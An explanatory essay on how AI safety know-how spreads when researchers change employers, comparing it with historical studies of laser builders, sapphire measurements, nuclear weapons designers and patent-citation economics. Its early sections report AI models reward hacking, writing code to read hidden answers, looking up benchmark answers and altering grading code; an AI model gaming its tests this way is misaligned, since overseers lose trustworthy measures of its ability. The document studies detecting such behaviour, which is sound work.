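# Movement of researchers between AI labs as a channel for transferring safety know-how

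## What safety know-how is and the ways it can reach another organisation

Safety know-how is the practical ability to train, test and monitor AI models so that they behave as intended, including judgement that isn't recorded in any paper. The people who have it work at a fairly small number of companies, government bodies and research groups, and they change employers often. When they move, they may bring know-how with them, but the transfer may be very small if the new employer already knew the same things or could have read them somewhere.

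Several kinds of organisation employ these people. Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI staff evaluate models and work on better ways of measuring them. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research assess the companies' models or safety practices. Nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study AI risk without selling models. These categories overlap, since METR is also a nonprofit. Some people who leave the labs found startups.

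### What the work involves

Safety researchers write rules for how a model should behave, choose the examples that teach those rules, run the training, build tests, and read many transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a model's attempt at a task, including every action it took. Only some of this work gets written down.

One safety problem is noticing that a model is gaming its reward. Training strengthens whatever scores well on some measure, which is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, the measure is a reward learned from people's comparisons of the model's outputs. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it "reward hacking" when a model finds a high-scoring strategy that nobody intended.

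OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how staff traced a mild case. In November 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look alarming at the time. Some months later the words became more frequent, and staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". They compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage nerdiness gave higher scores to the outputs with the words.

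Anyone with access to the data could repeat that comparison from the published account, but the account doesn't explain why the researcher thought two odd words were worth counting when no test score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. OpenAI later built new auditing tools, which will help the next investigator once someone suspects a problem.

METR had the same difficulty with more serious cheating. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that cheating is easy to spot when the model describes its plan, but that spotting it can otherwise require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. Some cases stayed unclear even then. In one programming task, the model often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming it had access to them. METR decided to count this as cheating, even though there was nothing to read. A guideline can record that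 decision, but the next borderline case will differ in some way the guideline does not cover.

Judging whether a test result is an artefact takes similar suspicion. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to reproduce published research results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, one of the company's researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%.

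An agent's benchmark score can overstate or understate its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agents that looked up benchmark answers online or altered the code that graded them, as well as agents that failed because a tool was missing. The catalogue is useful, and so is Anthropic's rule that nobody takes a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. But whoever reads the transcripts still has to recognise what is wrong with them.

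The third case is the choice of training data for a refusal policy, the rules on which requests a model should turn down. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe but general answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Training then scores each response for helpfulness, $h$, and for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and sets the reward to

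$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A very helpful answer that clearly breaks the policy has $s = 0$ and gets no reward. A safe refusal with $h = 0.5$ gets a reward of 0.5, so the model gets more reward by making its refusals useful. The paper also says the policy on illicit behaviour is based on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

OpenAI's published description of the method is detailed for a company, but it omits the training prompts and the proportions in which they were mixed, and those choices matter. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that 248 harmless examples built around the phrases that set off refusals did more to stop models refusing innocent requests than about 22,000 generic examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained only on the reasons for refusing made fewer false refusals than models trained on refusal statements,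 and that this held as the safety dataset grew from 256 examples to 2,048. So outsiders can work out some of what a lab's staff know about choosing data, but they have to repeat the experiments to do so.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge a person can use but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. Codified knowledge is set out in papers, code, data or manuals that others can use without meeting the people who wrote them. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge by its origin, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes. People acquire the somatic kind by physically interacting with the world. They acquire the collective kind by taking part in a group, and that knowledge resides in the group. Safety judgement looks more like the collective kind.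 If a team's sense of what counts as cheating is a shared habit, a member who leaves takes only part of it along.

Know-how that nobody has written down is different from know-how that nobody can write down, though discussions of talent tend to blur the two. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Only three reported results from more than one training run, and none stated how often training fails. Yet failure is common enough to matter. When they repeated one setup, changing only the random seed, about one run in five fell below the required standard. Whoever ran the training could have counted the failures and published the number.

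The early history of RLHF has more examples of this. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce a result that OpenAI had published in 2020, and listed over 20 details that they considered relevant. One concerns the end-of-text marker. Programmers commonly reuse it as padding, which training then ignores, so the model never learns to stop. Another was a typo in how OpenAI's paper described the reward model's starting weights, which the team caught only because OpenAI had also released its code. All of these details could be written down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, was written largely because the field had no standard references. According to its introduction, published results are often noisy and hard to reproduce.

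Nobody has measured how much know-how would be left if everyone wrote down everything they could. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* says the most coveted researchers are valued for their judgement about which ideas to pursue and their experience of running enormous experiments, beyond anything in papers or code. But Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of expertise that passes by direct contact "moot". The boundary between what can and can't be written down may also be shifting. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a way to infer experts' unwritten knowledge from their decisions and pass it to novices.

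### How know-how gets out

Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one organisation benefits from knowledge that another paid to produce. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, review a long line of research that treats employees who change firms as a main route for spillovers. Knowledge from safety research spreads by this route and by all the others.

Publication is the easiest way to share safety know-how with another organisation. UK AISI, for example, published an analysis of its own test transcripts, hoping that other evaluators would review theirs. In those transcripts, several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. Anyone can read such a paper, but it contains only what its authors choose to include.

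Shared code, tools and data can convey more than a description does, as the typo shows. They can even include people's judgments about particular examples. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect reward hacking, uses MALT as one of its sources, so developers of such systems can learn from METR's examples without meeting anyone who works there.

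In a joint project, people from different organisations work on the same problem without changing employer. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wrote *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide to reading transcripts, with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND, two universities and the firm Meridian Labs. They observe that much of the knowledge sat in blog posts and internal reports, and they turn some of it into instructions, such as checking successes that took suspiciously few steps or agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that its staff also advised the developers of Inspect Scout, the free software that the guide uses.

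Joint work can also bring a method into a lab without anyone changing jobs. METR wrote a prompt that makes a language model look for signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the private reasoning its o3 model had produced for 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the prompt had found real instances of reward hacking.

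Visits and secondments (postings from which the person later returns) temporarily bring people together in person. The argument for them is that some skills pass only through contact, as Collins found among laser builders in the 1970s.

The last channel is a change of employer, as when the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. The source organisation is the employer the researcher leaves, and the receiving organisation is the one the researcher joins. The receiving organisation may gain knowledge that the researcher learned elsewhere, which management researchers call learning by hiring. Researchers who move bring everything they know, including what they could not have explained in a paper. A move is also the only channel that takes the researcher away from the source organisation. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how departures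 interrupt projects and deprive labs of institutional knowledge.

### Three questions to ask of any move

If a researcher changes jobs and does good work at the new organisation, that shows only that the researcher is still capable. We need to answer three questions before we can call the move a transfer of know-how.

1. **Did the receiving organisation lack the knowledge before?** If its staff could already do the work, the hire added capacity.
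2. **Could another channel have carried it?** If a paper, a code release or a joint project would have done the job, the move was one route among several, and perhaps an expensive one.
3. **Did it spread beyond the mover?** Somebody else at the receiving organisation has to come to use it.

Suppose a new safety institute hires an engineer from a lab. Until then its staff have published whatever scores their software produced. The engineer reads transcripts before each release, finds broken graders in two of the institute's nine tests, and corrects the numbers. The knowledge was plainly new to the institute, so the hire passes on the first question. But the engineer works alone and writes nothing down, and colleagues learn only to send the results over for checking. After eighteen months the engineer leaves. The next release contains a score that a broken grader has halved, and no one notices.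 The institute had rented the skill, and on the third question the hire fails. (The second question has a mixed answer. Published guides would have told the staff to read transcripts, though perhaps not what to look for.)

Wang and colleagues argue that hiring AI specialists does not automatically embed their expertise in an organisation. They cite Meta, which reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025 and laid off more than 600 people from its AI division that October. This is weak evidence, since companies cut staff for many reasons. A better reason to expect trouble is that organisations differ in absorptive capacity, their ability to understand and use outside knowledge. The institute that most needs an engineer's expertise may have no staff able to learn it.

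### Why direct measurement is hard

Answering the first question requires knowing what the receiving organisation knew before the hire, and labs keep much of that private. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that an outsider who sees a model improve often cannot tell whether the cause was better alignment, better data or a changed prompt. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) found that no leading lab published the training data of its frontier models. Researchers who move also have reason to stay silent, because describing precisely what they brought with them could disclose a trade secret. In the summer of 2026, Apple was suing OpenAI for allegedly drawing confidential information out of Apple employees it was considering hiring.

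The researchers who move are also not a random sample. Axios lists money, computing power and influence over what gets built among their reasons, so they tend to go where resources already are. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of receiving firms took 55.8% of the incoming AI workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. If a lab's safety work improves after it recruits a well-known researcher, the recruit may be the cause, but the lab may equally have decided to spend more on safety and hired the researcher as part of that decision.

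Economists can partly correct for this when the sample is large. Wang and colleagues had over 460 million job records and more than 16,000 American companies, so they could use differences in how states enforce noncompete clauses (contract terms that bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time) to help separate the effect of hiring from its causes. But their main outcome was productivity, and Li and colleagues looked at firms' market value and earnings, none of which measures safety. These methods also would not work for a few dozen researchers moving among a handful of labs.

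That leaves public traces: who was named on which papers before and after a move, what the receiving organisation had already published, and whether colleagues continued the work after the mover left. These traces are fairly good evidence on the first and third questions. They are weakest on the second, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had stayed and only the paper had reached the other organisation.

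## What written instructions left out for laser builders and weapons designers

In the early 1970s, physicists at several laboratories tried to build the same new laser from the same published articles. Because it was easy to tell who had succeeded, their attempts came close to being a test, though an unintended one, of how much a paper can teach on its own.

### Copying the TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. This was hard to achieve because at higher pressures the electric current tends to arc through the gas instead of exciting it evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 but kept the result secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

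Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how other laboratories learned to build the laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built it or were trying to, by asking each one to name others. This method could miss a laboratory working alone from the published articles, the case that matters most here, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. He found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at five in North America that had helped to pass the technique to Britain.

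Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. One reason was that authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a publication proves you have done it but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Researchers at the British universities saw the other universities as rivals and were guarded in person too. Some hosts answered every question but volunteered nothing, so they seemed open while keeping back whatever the visitor did not know to ask about.

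Other gaps arose without any secrecy, because builders had no reason to ask about something they needed to know. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a capacitor. The circuit diagram shows that it connects to the top electrode, but not where to put it. The capacitor is big and heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench. The lead was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

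Sometimes the experts were wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

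Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from people who had already built the laser. Builders twice told Collins that they had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Eight of the 12 transfers he mapped relied on visits and telephone calls, often in several rounds because the first attempt after a visit tended to fail. The other four involved longer stays, such as visiting fellowships, student placements or periods of work at the source laboratory.

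### Measuring how long sapphire rings

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they would add less noise. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported Qs of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody elsewhere had got above about $5 \times 10^7$ before the summer of 1999, despite attempts at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

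The method is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and uses a laser to time how quickly the vibration dies away. But the result depends on the suspension as well as the crystal, so any energy lost to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes a good crystal look bad.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian results were real because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and they spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions without getting a Q higher than about $2 \times 10^7$. He then checked his notebooks and told them that this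 crystal was not as good as he had said, but they stayed convinced. He returned in 1999 with another, and after a further week they measured a Q above $10^8$.

Checkhov worked differently from the Glasgow group in several small ways. He pumped air out of the chamber for about half as long, accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement so he could fit in more runs. He hung the crystal on a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, where they had used piano wire. He greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, though some of them had skin too dry for it. Above all, he would go on adjusting for days when they would have accepted a repeated low figure as the answer.

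Some of this was already in print. In a 1985 book, Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But readers could not learn from the book how much fat to apply, and Collins points out that they could easily have taken the drawing as a schematic.

He sorts the knowledge that can pass during such visits into five kinds:

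- *Concealed knowledge* covers the tricks that experimenters keep to themselves or that journals have no room for.
- *Mismatched salience* arises when two groups attend to different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't think to ask. The length of the thread may belong here.
- *Ostensive knowledge* is what people can point to or demonstrate but cannot get across in words or pictures, such as the right amount of grease.
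- *Unrecognised knowledge* consists of habits that matter without the expert realising it. A visitor may copy them without either person noticing.
- *Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge* is the ability to do something, such as form a sentence in one's native language, without knowing how one does it. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to explain it.

Collins does not think any of the last kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared a scientific language. So his sapphire case is evidence about knowledge that people had not yet put into words, or could show but not describe. He expects much of it to become routine as scientists learn which steps matter or build equipment that performs them. He also suggests that papers should state how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so readers know how long to persist.

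### Whether weapons designers' skill could die out

If a skill passes only from person to person, a long enough break in practice could destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented this way, contrary to the common view. They argue that if design stopped for about two generations, the designers' judgement might vanish, and a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them in part, even if it still had the old documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

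Some of their evidence, in the version MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, is historical. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

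MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models left out some of the physics, so they had to judge when to trust the models. A recruit took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Many of those interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement, since they could argue that it needed tests to stay sharp. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computing specialists, who had some reason to deny it.

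The interviewees also remembered a small-scale loss of know-how. The United States paused testing for three years from 1958, and some senior people left towards the end of the pause. Those who remained came to trust their calculations more. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one recalled. A later test showed that the calculations had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

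The evidence from the spread of the bomb to other countries is more mixed. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on the project had worked at Los Alamos. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom compiled a manual from memory, but it took five years to copy the bomb. Of all the cases in these studies, this is the closest to know-how moving with staff, and what the staff knew was plainly not enough for Britain to do this quickly. But the comparison with the Soviet project is a poor measure of how much their knowledge helped, because Britain also had to produce its own nuclear material with fewer resources, and other parts of government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

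MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that a lack of personal contact with an earlier design team is not an absolute barrier, since the Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear weapons without extensive contact of this kind. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped them, and civilian nuclear engineering can supply some of the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that cruder weapons might need less judgement than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had designed.

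The American weapons complex later did forget how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. After the government closed the plant that made it, many of the experienced staff retired. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, officials decided in 2000 to restart production, and staff had to reconstruct the process from old records and build a new facility. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that they found a workable method only after repeated failures and an extra $69 million, and that the first refurbished warhead reached the Navy nearly a decade after the programme began.

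The knowledge did come back, though. In answers to questions from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the government described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that people had used the loss of expertise to justify designing new warheads, when production had only needed some emphasis. That argument is probably too dismissive of several years of failed attempts, but it is right that records, money and new experiments were enough in the end.

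The laboratories have continued to train successors since full nuclear testing ended. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a new generation of weapons scientists who learned using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the stockpile's reliability depends on expert judgement.

### Needing contact and needing a hire

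These studies are good evidence that passing on know-how often takes personal contact, but much weaker evidence that it takes a change of employer. Two thirds of the laser transfers happened through visits and calls. The longer stays look more like secondments than recruitment, although a "period of work" could include an earlier job. The sapphire measurement took three week-long visits. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had spread to others while the man who brought it still worked in Moscow.

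Contacts from past jobs and training did help laboratories learn from one another. The British laboratory that was furthest ahead with the laser shared its methods with a university group whose staff included a former colleague and co-author. A Scottish laboratory learned from Americans who, eight or ten years earlier, had studied under the same supervisor as one of its members. A researcher's move can therefore help to spread know-how years later, because people who once worked or trained together will answer each other's questions.

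Personal contact was not always necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian sapphire results. Written instructions also improved. By 1974 a journal had published a guide to one version of the laser with scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making the machining tool, much as later authors wrote down the details that early RLHF papers had omitted. An American laboratory that set out to follow the guide first telephoned its authors and changed the electrode material as a result. By then two Canadian firms had acquired rights to versions of the laser, and one British laboratory had bought a finished one after failing to build its own. Collins warns that his example was unusually favourable to his argument, since the field was new and experimental and few people had learned its skills as students.

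Hiring makes more sense than visiting where visits are impossible or too short. The laser builders' most generous host was so far ahead of the British universities that it had little to fear from them, but it still found the number of enquiries a burden. Frontier AI companies are much closer rivals and have more to lose by letting one another's staff watch them work. A recruit, unlike a host, has an incentive to volunteer what the new employer doesn't know to ask, within the limits of any duty of confidentiality. And if AI safety judgement takes anything like the five or ten years that weapons designers described, nobody will learn it in a week. But one recruit may bring only part of the knowledge. Britain had over twenty veterans of Los Alamos, and there were still parts of the work that none of them had done.

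## How much knowledge followed engineers and inventors who changed firms

The studies of lasers and bombs each followed one technique through a few laboratories. Economists have mostly used records of thousands of job changes to estimate how much knowledge moves on average. They cannot observe what anyone learned, so they look for signs of it in patents, wages and company accounts.

### Why firms struggle to keep what they know

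In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of information and argued that a competitive market would probably produce too little of it. Information is often expensive to discover and very cheap to pass on. A firm that sells it to one customer may lose control of it, because that customer can reproduce it at little cost. A firm that keeps it for its own products still tends to reveal some of it by using it. Employees who change firms spread it further. Arrow thought patents and other legal protections were only a partial barrier, because nobody can define an item of information precisely enough to separate it from similar ones.

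Arrow thought this leakage had a benefit, because society gains most from existing information when everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. But a firm that expects to lose its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. Arrow also noticed that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Hiring partly avoids this problem, because an employer can judge researchers by their past work without first learning what they know.

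Arrow discussed the movement of staff in a single sentence and gave no evidence. To test whether staff carried knowledge between firms, economists needed a way to recognise a piece of knowledge after it had moved.

### Patent citations as a trace

Most studies of this question used patents. Applicants for a US patent must list the earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and the examiner can add others. The patent also names the inventors and usually their employer. If an engineer's successive patents list different firms, the engineer has probably changed jobs, and a researcher can count how often the new employer's patents cite the engineer's earlier ones. A citation can show that someone used an idea even if they learned it another way. For example, a doctoral student who cites a supervisor's papers may have learned the ideas in conversation.

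Patent records are an imperfect trace of the knowledge that moves with inventors. Lawyers add citations to avoid litigation or clarify a claim, and examiners add many that the inventor may never have seen. In large samples, citations still match other evidence of knowledge flows fairly well, but a single citation may not reflect any flow at all. Job changes are also hard to identify. Dindaroğlu (2014), in *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows*, cites an estimate that only about 12% of inventors who appear under two or more organisations had changed employer. Most of the others had done contract research or consulting, founded a company, or worked for a firm that merged with another. Inventors who stop patenting after a move, perhaps because their new job is to teach others, drop out of the data.

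Patents are also codified knowledge. An unwritten habit or judgement will affect patent citations only if it helps someone use a patented invention.

In one of the first studies of this kind, Almeida and Kogut (1999) tracked semiconductor engineers through their patents. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, where engineers often moved between nearby firms and seldom left the area. Silicon Valley is the famous example. In the 1970s, its electronics firms lost more than 35% of their staff in an average year. The regional pattern fits Arrow's suggestion, but engineers in the same region also share universities, suppliers and friends, so the pattern can't show how much of the knowledge spread through job changes.

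### Engineers who took chip-making abroad

Engineers who leave the country are easier to study in this respect, because they move away from most of those local contacts. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, examined the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer under three conditions:

- the hiring firm's research depended less on its own past work;
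- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew;
- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

All three make sense if the gain comes from knowledge the firm lacked. A firm that hires one more specialist in its main field gets extra capacity, and its existing methods may displace whatever the newcomer did differently.

A companion paper, *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), covers 28 engineers who moved from American chip firms to Korean or Taiwanese ones. The 82 patents they filed after moving contained 572 citations. Song and colleagues matched each cited patent with another from the same technology class and about the same date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's former employer significantly more often than the matched patents did. They also came from the engineer's old region more often, but that difference could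 have been due to chance.

This result shows that engineers went on using what they had learned in their old jobs, but not that anyone in Korea or Taiwan learned it from them, since the test counts only the engineers' own patents. Song and colleagues relied on interviews and company documents for evidence of such learning, and their account of Samsung is the most detailed.

Samsung entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983 with little relevant experience. NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license their designs to it. Micron, then a young company short of money, agreed to sell designs for two generations of chip but was reluctant to reveal anything that would help Samsung develop the next one. Samsung also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with engineers from firms such as IBM, Intel and National Semiconductor, many of them Korean. Some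 Korean chip firms paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their own chief executives.

The laboratory helped Samsung master the design and production process for the first of these chips in six months, though competitors had predicted that Samsung could not make it within three years. Ten months later the laboratory had its own design for the next generation, which was rated better than the one Samsung had licensed from Micron.

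Samsung also used the laboratory to train engineers from Korea and encouraged joint research between the American and Korean sites. In 1989, 14 of its 36 development team leaders had worked abroad, but engineers trained in Korea took over more of the key posts as the company caught up. Some junior engineers then left for Hyundai and LG and took the newest techniques with them. When Hyundai tried to recruit two of Samsung's senior engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the President of Korea to intervene, and both men returned to Samsung.

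Samsung's case therefore holds up on all three questions about a move, because the company lacked the knowledge, licences carried only some of it, and people other than the recruits came to use it. However, people study this case because it succeeded, and Samsung did far more than hire a few experts. The laboratory employed 260 local engineers at its peak, equipment makers helped the company a great deal, and in 1987 Samsung spent 12.6% of its sales on research and development.

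### What firms did with a recruit's earlier inventions

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied how much more a firm uses an inventor's earlier inventions after hiring the inventor. As with the AI labs, the effect of hiring is hard to isolate because firms choose whom to hire. A firm moving into batteries may recruit a battery expert whose patents it would have cited anyway.

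In their 2010 working paper, they dealt with this by matching 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later changed firms, to control patents. Each control was from the same year and technology class, by an inventor at a different firm who did not move in the following 12 years. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent, year by year, before and after the move. If the firm was simply taking more interest in the technology, its citations to the control should have risen too.

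It is rare for a particular firm to cite a particular patent in a particular year, so the averages are easier to read per 1,000 patents:

| Citations a year from the hiring firm, per 1,000 patents | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 14.0 | 39.6 | +25.6 |
| Control patents | 5.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |

Someone who looked only at the years after the move would compare 39.6 with 6.1 and credit hiring with 33.5 extra citations. But the hiring firms had cited the future recruits' patents more often even before they hired them, by 14.0 to 5.1. They tended to recruit people whose work they already used. A difference-in-differences estimate removes that head start by comparing the two changes:

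$$(39.6 - 14.0) - (6.1 - 5.1) = 25.6 - 1.0 = 24.6.$$

About a quarter of the apparent effect existed before anyone moved. The calculation assumes that, without the hire, citations to both groups of patents would have changed by the same amount. The older studies relied on a stronger assumption, that the two groups would have received equal numbers of citations.

Singh and Agrawal's main estimate comes from a regression that applies the same logic while allowing for each patent's age and the calendar year:

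$$y_{it} = a_i + b\,P_{it} + d\,(R_i \times P_{it}) + \text{age and year effects} + e_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of citations that patent $i$ receives from the hiring firm in year $t$, and $a_i$ is its usual level. $P_{it}$ equals 1 after the move and 0 before it, while $R_i$ equals 1 for a recruit's patent and 0 for a control. The coefficient $b$ measures any general rise in the firm's interest, $d$ measures the extra rise for recruits' patents, and $e_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of $d$ was 28.3 citations per 1,000 patents, a 202% increase over the 14.0 that recruits' patents received before the move. The published version reports an increase of about 219%, so firms used a recruit's earlier inventions roughly three times as much as before.

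The hiring firms had begun citing the recruits' patents slightly more in the two years before the move, which suggested that the controls were not similar enough. The study therefore used a second sample in which the patents in each pair were also similar in earlier citations, the inventor's experience and the time the patent office took to grant them. In this sample the early rise disappeared and the estimate hardly changed, at 29.6 per 1,000. However, only 2,543 of the 3,976 patents could be matched, and the unmatched ones were those that hiring firms had cited most before the move.

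Even so, they prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it. If a firm turns to an inventor's specific line of work in the same year that it hires the inventor for some other reason, their method will wrongly attribute the change to the hire. They also cannot say what would happen if a firm recruited inventors at random, because they observed only the people whom firms wanted to hire.

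Every invention in the study was already described in a public patent, but the hiring firms made little use of these patents for years, until the inventors arrived. Publication alone had not been enough to get the ideas used. Perhaps the inventors knew things that the patents left out, or perhaps the firms had paid the patents little attention.

How much knowledge moves with inventors probably depends on the technology. Dindaroğlu's review describes a 2002 study of liquid-crystal displays, in which Stolpe found no connection between inventors' moves and knowledge flows. Stolpe attributed this to people in that field being able to write down most of what they knew. If so, hiring an expert adds least in fields with a good written record.

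### How much of it was the recruit

Singh and Agrawal then asked who was doing the citing. They removed every citation from a patent on which the recruit was an inventor, and then every citation from people who had previously patented with the recruit. The extra 29.6 citations per 1,000 patents divide as follows:

| Who cited the recruit's earlier patents | Extra citations a year, per 1,000 patents | Share of the increase |
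|---|---|---|
| The recruit | 13.5 | 46% |
| The recruit's past co-inventors | 6.6 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the firm | 9.5 | 32% |

Almost half of what looked like a firm learning from its recruit was the recruit continuing earlier work, and less than a third came from colleagues who had never patented with the recruit.

For at least eight years after moving, recruits still accounted for more than a third of the hiring firm's citations to their own earlier patents. Singh and Agrawal had expected this share to shrink quickly as colleagues picked up the ideas, but it barely fell. They quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning that what an organisation has learned "is stored in individual heads", and that its permanence depends on what people leave behind when they go.

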